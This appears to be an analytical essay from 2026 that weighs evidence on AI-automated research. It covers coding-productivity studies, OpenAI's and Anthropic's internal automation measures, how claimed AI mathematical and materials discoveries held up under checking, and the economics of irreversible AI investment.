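Researchers can study company records instead of recruiting volunteers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The officer chose to measure output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. By April 2026 the average active programmer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2.

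Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that programmers using AI as heavily as this company did in April 2026 produced 1.46 times as many pull requests. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

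The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the programmers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Each reviewer also had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Engineers did not reverse changes more often, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. He and colleagues did not measure how much the extra code accomplished.

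Adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in software projects started since 2022 but by only about 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. This fits the METR trial, where programmers working on mature projects were slower when they used AI.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It matched those who adopted AI tools with similarly active programmers from a year earlier. Those who adopted everything up to the latest autonomous agents wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180 percent more sets of changes, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software.

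The three economists also looked at four large app stores. More new apps were appearing overall, but their total use had not risen, judging by downloads and ratings in the first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where AI could also be creating value.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI's output can replace human effort at later stages, such as reviewing code. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a simple version with one stage and equal weights, which is less detailed than their model,

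output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is what AI produces, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A grows without limit while H stays at 1, output rises to only about 1.26. This would be a serious obstacle to an automated researcher, but only while people remain necessary at the later stages. OpenAI's claim implies that AI will take over many of those stages too. A better early sign than faster coding would therefore be AI reviewing work and choosing experiments without a loss of quality.

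### What the companies have measured

In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", on the schedule Altman had announced the previous October. OpenAI defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified tasks that people assign to it, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completed such tasks only occasionally might qualify. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. His opinion is useful because he knows the work, but he also works for the company making the claim.

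OpenAI reported that agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. An agent that ran for eight hours and achieved nothing would still add a day to the agents' total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

The figures on human help are more informative. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep up with these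 measures.

Anthropic's index is more systematic. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company sorted about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work (AL4), up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, a second Claude model may not correct the error.

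Even if the index's ratings are right, they could be consistent with either a modest speed-up or a doubling of the work staff can do. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time, and AI removes nine-tenths of the human time from the 26 percent that it leads. If it saves no time on the 64 percent where it collaborates, staff could do about 1.3 times as much work. If it halves the time there, they could do about 2.2 times as much. Research could speed up by less than this, because experiments need time and computing power, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

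Asking staff how much faster they work wouldn't settle this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, a possibility that makes a score of zero at AL5 less reassuring.

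### Who can check?

Outsiders can look at some of this activity directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17 percent of pull requests had traceable signs of AI-written code. Human review was less common where there was more evidence of automation. Other people reviewed fewer than 30 percent of pull requests from contributors classed as "fleet operators", down from about 50 percent in early 2024. But companies probably keep their most important research code private, and programmers can use AI without leaving a trace.

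| Evidence | Who measured it | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores | ARC Prize | Partly: the testing software is public, but not all the games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | METR, with access from OpenAI | Partly: OpenAI could block conclusions that used its private information |
| The 2025 developer trial | METR | Yes: METR published the data |
| Pull requests at one company | Outside academics | Only with the company's permission |
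| Code and releases on GitHub | Outside economists | Partly: they also used private Microsoft data |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic's 26 percent | Anthropic, using Claude | Not yet |

The last two rows matter most for the claim about automated research, and they are the hardest to check. Checking them may soon become easier at Anthropic. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to its employees'. They could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. If they agreed with Claude on most ratings, the index would be much stronger evidence.

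### Recording a probability

The last step is to combine this evidence with a base rate. Of the ten dated claims from the deep-learning era whose deadlines have passed, three came true, and the State of AI Report counted 48 percent of its own predictions as hits. Neither group closely matches a company's target more than two years ahead, but one-third, or odds of 1 to 2, is a reasonable starting point.

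Anthropic's index is the strongest evidence for raising the probability above one-third. If OpenAI has a similar share of work at AL4, and that share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it will pass one-half in about February 2027. This extrapolation is weak because it uses only two measurements from a rival company, and AI probably takes over the easiest work first. Someone who thinks such growth is twice as likely if OpenAI will meet the restated target as if it won't would raise the probability to 50 percent. Someone who distrusts the self-rating might think the growth is only 1.2 times as likely, which gives 38 percent.

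A person who settles on 50 percent should be willing to take either side of an even bet. The bettors would need to agree in advance what happens if OpenAI never lets outside evaluators see its records, perhaps by returning the stakes. They could also agree on what evidence would change their minds. Suppose that in September 2027, AI still needs human intervention on most of the tasks it completes that would take a person several days. If that result is four times as likely if OpenAI will miss the target as if it will meet it, the person who said 50 percent should now say 20 percent.

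## What happened when claims of AI discoveries were checked?

Other people can check a claimed discovery as soon as someone publishes the evidence, whereas they can't score a forecast until its deadline. The result may be false. The claim can also overstate novelty, if someone had already found all or part of a true result, or autonomy, if people did more of the work than the announcement suggests. Unlike a false theorem, a true one is still useful when an AI system gets too much credit for it.

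### Ten "unsolved" problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began cataloguing them on a website. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

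Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil's claim was false, although Sellke had worded his accurately. Bloom recognised the mistake at once, so checking was quick. Marcus recounts that mathematicians and AI researchers objected within hours, and Weil later deleted his post.

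The model found ten real solutions, but it was a mistake to call them new. Finding a forgotten solution is still useful work, so *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) undersells the model by saying it had simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. Bloom's site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of these changes also came from rediscovering or verifying old solutions (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

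### From finding proofs to producing them

Seven months later, in May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counts this among AI's significant autonomous contributions to mathematics. By then, it would have been wrong to conclude from Weil's mistake that language models could only look up answers.

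OpenAI followed this with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and at least one of the ten again drew the complaint about novelty. That result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. The estimate may still be new, but Scientific American reported that its proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator, which the new paper presented as original. Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research.

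A list of successes can't show how often a model succeeds. Epoch AI designed a test to measure this, and *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Bloom picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting problems still open in August 2026, choosing only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each of five AI models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check.

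A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218. It proved another in 16 hours for $247.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. It solved one of the original two in all six attempts, but two of the new ones in only one attempt out of three, so the result of a single attempt depends partly on luck. Successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. A company that reported only its successful attempts could make the same research look dozens or hundreds of times cheaper.

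### What does a machine-checked proof establish?

Epoch AI's test uses Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A mathematician can therefore trust a proof even from an unreliable author, such as a language model that produced thousands of wrong arguments before finding it.

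The kernel checks only the statement that someone has written in Lean, which may differ from the one mathematicians care about. Consider the claim that for any whole numbers a and b from zero upwards,

(a − b) + b = a

In ordinary arithmetic, (a − b) + b = a is always true. But the natural numbers in the proof assistant Lean have no negatives, so Lean sets 2 − 3 equal to 0. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is then 3, and Lean will accept a disproof of the claim. The disproof is valid under Lean's definition but doesn't apply to ordinary subtraction. Definitions in research mathematics are much longer and can contain similar differences that are easy to miss.

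People therefore have to compare the formal statement with the original problem. For the Erdős test, 50 of the 68 statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A program named Comparator checks that a model has proved exactly the statement it was given and has not added its own axioms. Lean could contain bugs, though Epoch AI expects them to let through very few false proofs.

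Formal proofs can also be very long. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model may therefore fail Epoch AI's test even though it has found the right idea. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new or important, or how much help the model had.

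### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium problems asks whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown that this can happen.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents working together reached the result in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Anyone can run the Lean check, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, so readers can verify the mathematics without relying on OpenAI.

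Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages, which one of them said were "not written for humans". The Clay Institute more cautiously called the problem "apparently" solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The institute's prize rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

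The proof has held up so far, but it builds heavily on earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Their method needed an outside force too irregular for the prize problem, so the remaining step was to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

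OpenAI's account also shows how much its researchers guided the agents. The researchers chose the problem after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved it, and assigned different versions of it to different groups of agents. When some agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers gave that solution to the others and moved agents from other Millennium problems to this one. They collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. The agents still found the proof, but the claim that "an AI solved it in 88 hours" leaves out these decisions.

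The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used several AI models, including OpenAI's, to solve related problems. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work, which a Lean check can't confirm or rule out. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before publication, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

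Some mathematicians also object that OpenAI solved the wrong version of the problem. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many regard the version with no outside force as the real one. But the Clay Institute's official wording allows a smooth force, so OpenAI did answer the question the institute asked. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims to settle the version without a force. Their proof depends on a numerical calculation that they had not yet released, according to *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026), so outsiders could not finish checking it.

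### Certified in a day

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he announced on the same day, has fared better. On 21 November two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified the statement and the proof as correct, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's statement matched the one in the library. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, too many for a person to read in a day.

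The certification came a day before Alexandr Wang cited the result as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. He therefore had better grounds for treating the problem as solved than reports still calling the proof unverified would suggest. The certification does not settle whether the proof supports his conclusion about superintelligence.

Alpöge was also frank about who did what. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits he isn't yet an expert in those parts of the argument. As a result, mathematicians know the hypothesis is true, but no one can fully explain why yet.

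### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, far more than specialists could read quickly, grouped into 372 families of related results. It withdrew three of them the next day, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. The theorems may still be true, but the withdrawn manuscripts do not prove them.

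OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4 percent, but that covers only what came to light within a day, so the true error rate could be much higher. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). People have to check the rest by reading them.

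OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. That is roughly eleven problems for each family of results, although a family may not correspond to exactly one problem. OpenAI also consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that this group confirmed the breakthroughs, but Mediafax quotes the group as saying that its participation did not validate the results.

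The claim about autonomy is harder to check. OpenAI said that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, but it didn't publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* noted exceptions to the usual procedure, including a paper on the Riemann zeta function that people had edited for readability.

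Bloom's list provides the best outside evidence that the release contains important new mathematics. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's release, and Epoch AI links to the Lean proofs. This result can't be compared with Astra's two out of 68, because OpenAI used a stronger model and its own procedure. But a year after Weil's post, OpenAI had solved several problems that Bloom considered open and important.

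### Enzymes and crystals

Natural scientists have no equivalent of Lean, the software mathematicians use to check formal proofs. To check a claim, they have to repeat experiments, search the literature and find out who knew what, which usually takes much longer.

On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, Anthropic overstated how much of the discovery was new, though the enzyme system could still be real and Claude could still have contributed something useful. Dated laboratory records and complete transcripts of the group's conversations with Claude would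 show which ideas the group had supplied.

Google DeepMind made a much larger claim when it announced 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising, and compared this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* (2023), by Amil Merchant and colleagues, describes GNoME, the system that predicted which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals. A neural network proposes candidates and estimates their energy, and a slower physical calculation checks the promising ones. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds.

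Other laboratories had made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted. This is good evidence that its predictions can be right, but weaker evidence of discovery, because those laboratories made the crystals without its help.

About five months later, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri published a critique in *Chemistry of Materials*. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many of the predictions were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical use. They also thought DeepMind should have called its results compounds rather than materials, because a material has to be useful for something. DeepMind stood by its paper. The calculations may well be sound, but most of the work of finding new materials comes after listing crystals that should be stable.

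A companion paper from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that a robotic laboratory, the "A-Lab", had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds, in which different kinds of atom share the same positions at random. The computer predictions had assumed that each kind of atom keeps to its own positions, so a known disordered compound could be mistaken for a new ordered one. The robots had made real substances, and the main mistake was in identifying them.

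### A study without reliable data

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He wrote that a large American company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in stages, in random order. Those with the tool reportedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. People wanted this kind of evidence about AI and research, and newspapers and other researchers soon cited the paper. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it publicly.

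In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked the two economists about the study. They could not resolve his doubts and took them to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. In May 2025 MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details, citing privacy law.

The paper had circulated for about six months by then. Its readers could judge the statistical methods, but they couldn't see the data or contact the unnamed company, so even expert praise showed only that the results would be important if the data were real. Its withdrawal doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists, but anyone who had raised their estimate of AI's effect on research because of the 44 percent figure no longer has a reason for the increase.

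## Which consequences of acting on a promise can be undone?

Irreversibility is the degree to which people cannot undo a decision's effects without unacceptable loss. Someone who believed a study that MIT has since disowned can stop believing it, but a company that built a data centre or dismissed its support staff because of a promise about AI won't get everything back if it changes its mind. It can be sensible to act on a doubtful promise if a mistake would be easy to reverse, and to hold back from acting on a fairly likely one if a mistake would be permanent.

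### What is it worth to wait?

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed it by asking whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it until its value became clearer. Because developed land can't be restored, preserving it keeps both choices open. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to business investment in 1994.

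Suppose a project costs 100 and will return either 250 or nothing, with equal odds. Building it now is worth, on average,

0.5 × 250 − 100 = 25

If the company can wait until it knows which return it would get, it will build only in the good case. Waiting is therefore worth

0.5 × (250 − 100) = 75

The difference of 50 is the option value, which comes from avoiding an even chance of losing 100. A manager who made only the first calculation would build, because 25 is better than nothing, and would give up a choice worth three times as much.

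Two changes to the example can together reverse the advice to wait. If the company could recover half its outlay after a failure, building now would be worth 50 instead of 25. If waiting cut the return on success by 40 percent, from 250 to 150, perhaps because a rival got there first, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × (150 − 100), or 25, the same as building now in the original example.

More generally, let p be the chance of success, C the cost, R the return, s the share of the cost that the company recovers after a failure, and d the share of the return that it loses by waiting. If the project would still be worth building after the delay, waiting is better when

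(1 − p) × (1 − s) × C > p × d × R

If half the cost is recoverable and delay puts 40 percent of the return at risk, waiting avoids an average loss of 25 (the left side) but gives up an average return of 50 (the right side), so the company should build at once.

Anthony Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the environmental and business versions of option value have the same mathematical form. Both equal the average result of choosing after the facts are known minus the result of the best choice based on present averages, which is 75 − 25 in the original example. The difference can't be negative, because someone who learns more can ignore the new information. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, later separated the value of learning after waiting from the net value of waiting. When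 delay costs 40 percent of the return, a company that has already waited would still pay up to 25 to learn the outcome, but waiting has no overall advantage over building now.

Fisher's explanation also implies that waiting is valuable only to someone who learns from it. A company can't always find out whether customers will pay for an AI service without building any of it, but it can often build a small part first. If spending the first 20 of the 100 is enough to reveal the outcome, the project is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 20, or 65, which is closer to the 75 from waiting than to the 25 from building everything at once.

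A company may also lose much more by waiting than society does. If Amazon delays a data centre and Microsoft wins its customers, Amazon loses the return but the customers still get the service. Each company can therefore have a good reason to hurry even if everyone would be better off learning more first.

### What makes a mistake hard to reverse?

The most obvious thing the formula suggests checking before acting on a promise is how much of the cost could be recovered. The OECD describes equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, as a typical irreversible investment. An AI chip has many possible owners, but most of them want it for the same purpose. If demand for AI fell, they would be trying to sell at the same time, so a chip's resale value is likely to be lowest when its owner most needs the money.

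A short-lived machine loses its value quickly, but its owner can correct the mistake of buying it by not replacing it. A building lasts longer, but finding a new use for it may take years, and its owner may have to pay for it all that time.

Failure also becomes more harmful as people make further decisions that depend on the original one. Economists and historians call the result lock-in. Failure does much less harm if people can still return to the alternative, but later decisions can make that difficult. In American cities that grew up around the car, for example, a family in a distant suburb can sell its car but still needs some way to get to work. Similarly, a company that rebuilds its customer service around a chatbot may lose the staff who knew the old procedures, and its other departments may adapt to the new ones.

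In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus argues that people could still shut AI off, and that they don't mainly because of greed. He is probably right that it is technically possible. But once hospitals, banks and software companies rely on AI for daily work, shutting it off would also force some of them to rebuild what it replaced.

How soon a mistake becomes visible also matters. A wrong answer to a customer may bring a complaint the same day, whereas a shortage of experienced engineers can take a decade to appear. Finally, the person who decides may not be the one who bears the consequences. This affects whether the decision-maker bothers to wait, though not how much of the damage people can repair.

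David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described how these factors can work against each other in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. It is harder than the one Arrow and Fisher studied, because in their model the land stays undeveloped while its owner learns. A technology usually continues to spread while governments study it, so waiting doesn't necessarily preserve their options.

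### How much are companies spending?

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their combined plans for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion and thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Over the past twelve months, the four companies had about $62 billion left after capital spending, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Amazon went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

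Not all of this money is a bet on superintelligence. Fitzgerald found no mentions of superintelligence by Amazon or Google in their latest results. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that customers still wanted more computing than the company could supply. If that demand continues, most of the data centres could pay for themselves even if AI never surpasses people.

Some of that demand depends on the larger promises, though. Cloud companies count future orders from OpenAI and Anthropic in their backlog, and have invested billions of dollars in both. NOWnews' *穆迪示警AI燒錢！科技巨頭明年豪砸1兆美元 走向「重資產時代」* reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's calls this a circular ecosystem. If investors stopped believing in AGI and gave the AI companies less money, the cloud companies could lose large customers and part of the value of their investments at the same time.

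### Chips and buildings after a failure

About 65 percent of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent went on data centres, which it expects to last seven to 40 years. If the demand Alphabet expected arrives six years late, this servers and networking equipment will have reached the end of its planned life. Some of it may still work, but newer machines will probably do the same job more cheaply.

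Companies estimate the accounting lifetimes of their own chips, and Alphabet uses six years. If better chips make today's obsolete in three years, owners will lose the money twice as fast as that schedule implies. The loss will be smaller if old chips remain good enough for routine work.

This is the main weakness of a popular comparison with the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Executives claimed at the time that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling roughly every year. Companies laid far more optical fibre than customers needed, and two of the largest, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. But the fibre stayed usable for decades. Later owners bought it cheaply and could increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end.

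Land, buildings and grid connections could be reused after an AI bust, as fibre-optic cable was after the telecom bust. Servers, which account for most of the spending, would be harder to reuse, like the equipment at the ends of the cable. But Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have large profitable businesses that could absorb a loss, while many telecom companies had little other income. Telecom companies also had huge amounts of idle fibre, whereas Microsoft says it is short of capacity. Even so, a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of demand in 2029, when many of the data centres now under construction will be open.

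Power plants last longer than most data centres. A plant connected to the public grid can sell its electricity to someone else if a data centre closes, so it is easier to reuse than one that serves a single site. Households may still have to pay for capacity they don't need if a utility has added the cost to their bills. The owner of a gas or coal plant can shut it early, but much of the carbon dioxide already released will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

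### Debts, leases and promises to buy

*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) is fairly reassuring about the borrowing behind the AI boom. Amazon has issued $63 billion of bonds this year, plus about $36 billion in foreign currencies, and Alphabet has issued $45 billion plus about $35 billion. Since the end of 2024, the largest cloud companies' debts have grown by $365 billion, but their annual earnings have grown by $323 billion. Brill expects them to run a deficit of about $200 billion in 2027 and return to a surplus by 2029.

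Brill's figures leave out the important cost of replacing servers about every six years. He uses earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and depreciation is how accountants record equipment wearing out. Brill also manages bond portfolios at Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt, though he does warn that companies could build ahead of demand.

Companies have committed larger sums through contracts that don't count as debt. In *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion*, Kundu repeated Nikkei Asia's estimate of five companies' "hidden" debts. In *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, Leung (2026) checked the estimate against the companies' filings and found about $430 billion of actual borrowing. The $1.65 trillion consisted of $821 billion in leases that had not yet begun and $829 billion in commitments to buy or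 build things, all of which the companies had disclosed. Leung works for a company that sells financial data tools, but anyone can check the filings.

Leung is right that a lease on an unfinished building is not a loan, but a company can undo the commitment only if it can cancel the lease. Leung stresses that these contracts are not optional spending plans, and their terms run from one year to 30. Moody's treats the leases as equivalent to debt. By September it put the five companies' off-balance-sheet commitments at $2.8 trillion, up from $350 billion in 2023, according to 杨 in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*. Moody's added that some of this would never be spent.

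A data-centre lease can also outlast the servers inside the building. Oracle has agreed to $288 billion of data-centre leases that have not yet started, with terms of 15 to 19 years, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion*. If its servers last six years, Oracle will have to buy three or four sets to keep a building in use for the whole lease. It could stop buying after the first, but it would still owe the rent unless it renegotiated or found another tenant.

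### Who bears the loss?

A company can refinance its debts or go bankrupt, but bankruptcy mostly moves a loss from owners to lenders, which can change the decision to build. In the original example, the owners might put up 30 and borrow the other 70 from lenders who can claim only the project itself. If the lenders charge no interest, building now is worth 60 to the owners on average and the lenders expect to lose 35, so the whole project is still worth only 25. Lenders who understood the odds would ask for 140 back if the project succeeded, which would return the owners' average gain to 25. Borrowing therefore encourages rash building mainly when lenders misjudge the risk or somebody else has guaranteed the loan.

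Lenders seem to be distinguishing between borrowers. In October 2026 Musk said debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. He had an interest in saying so, because SpaceX itself rents out computing power. But Morgan Stanley's analysts also thought higher borrowing costs were dividing the industry, and named Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft as the companies able to withstand them, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry*.

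CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, is much more exposed. In the second quarter of 2026 it paid $640 million in interest, about a quarter of its $2.6 billion revenue. The Standard's *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says* reports that Moody's warns of a wave of private loans coming due between 2027 and 2029. OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 falls in the same period. If that target slips by two years, OpenAI can announce a new date, but a weaker company that borrowed based on such promises may not be able to get new loans.

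Some of the loss would fall on people who never chose to invest in AI. Pension funds own shares and bonds in these companies, and towns may have built roads or granted tax breaks for a data centre that then closes. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value in one day in October, although investors were worried about its search business as well as its spending. Share prices can recover as quickly as they fall, and a lower price doesn't destroy any servers, but a worker who retires while prices are down may never make up the difference.

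### Layoffs and rehiring

Cutting jobs looks easier to reverse than building a data centre, since the employer can hire again. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company. Its staff fell from 5,500 to 3,400 while it promoted an AI assistant that it said did the work of hundreds of support agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had relied too heavily on AI to cut costs, and it began hiring people for customer service again.

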